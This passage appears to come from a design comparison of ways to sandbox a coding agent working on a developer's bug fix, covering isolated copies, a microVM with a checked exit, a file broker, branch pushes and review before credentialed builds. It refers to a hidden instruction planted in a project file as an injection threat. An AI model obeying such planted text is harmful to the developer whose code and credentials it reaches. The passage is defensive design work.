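| Push the branch | One push to a new branch of the developer's repository | Nothing until the developer reviews the branch for merging | A build job may run harmful code as soon as the branch arrives |

The hidden instruction fails in the first and third designs because the file isn't there. The third design also lets the agent fetch another package and push its work while the developer is away. But somebody has to maintain the proxy, and the git host should hold back any build that uses credentials until a person has reviewed the branch.

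For this bug fix, the isolated copy is best if the developer already knows which packages it needs. If the agent has to discover them as it works, the microVM with a checked exit is worth the extra upkeep. The broker makes most sense when the agent has to work on the real files, for example because the project depends on Mac software that won't run in a Linux microVM.
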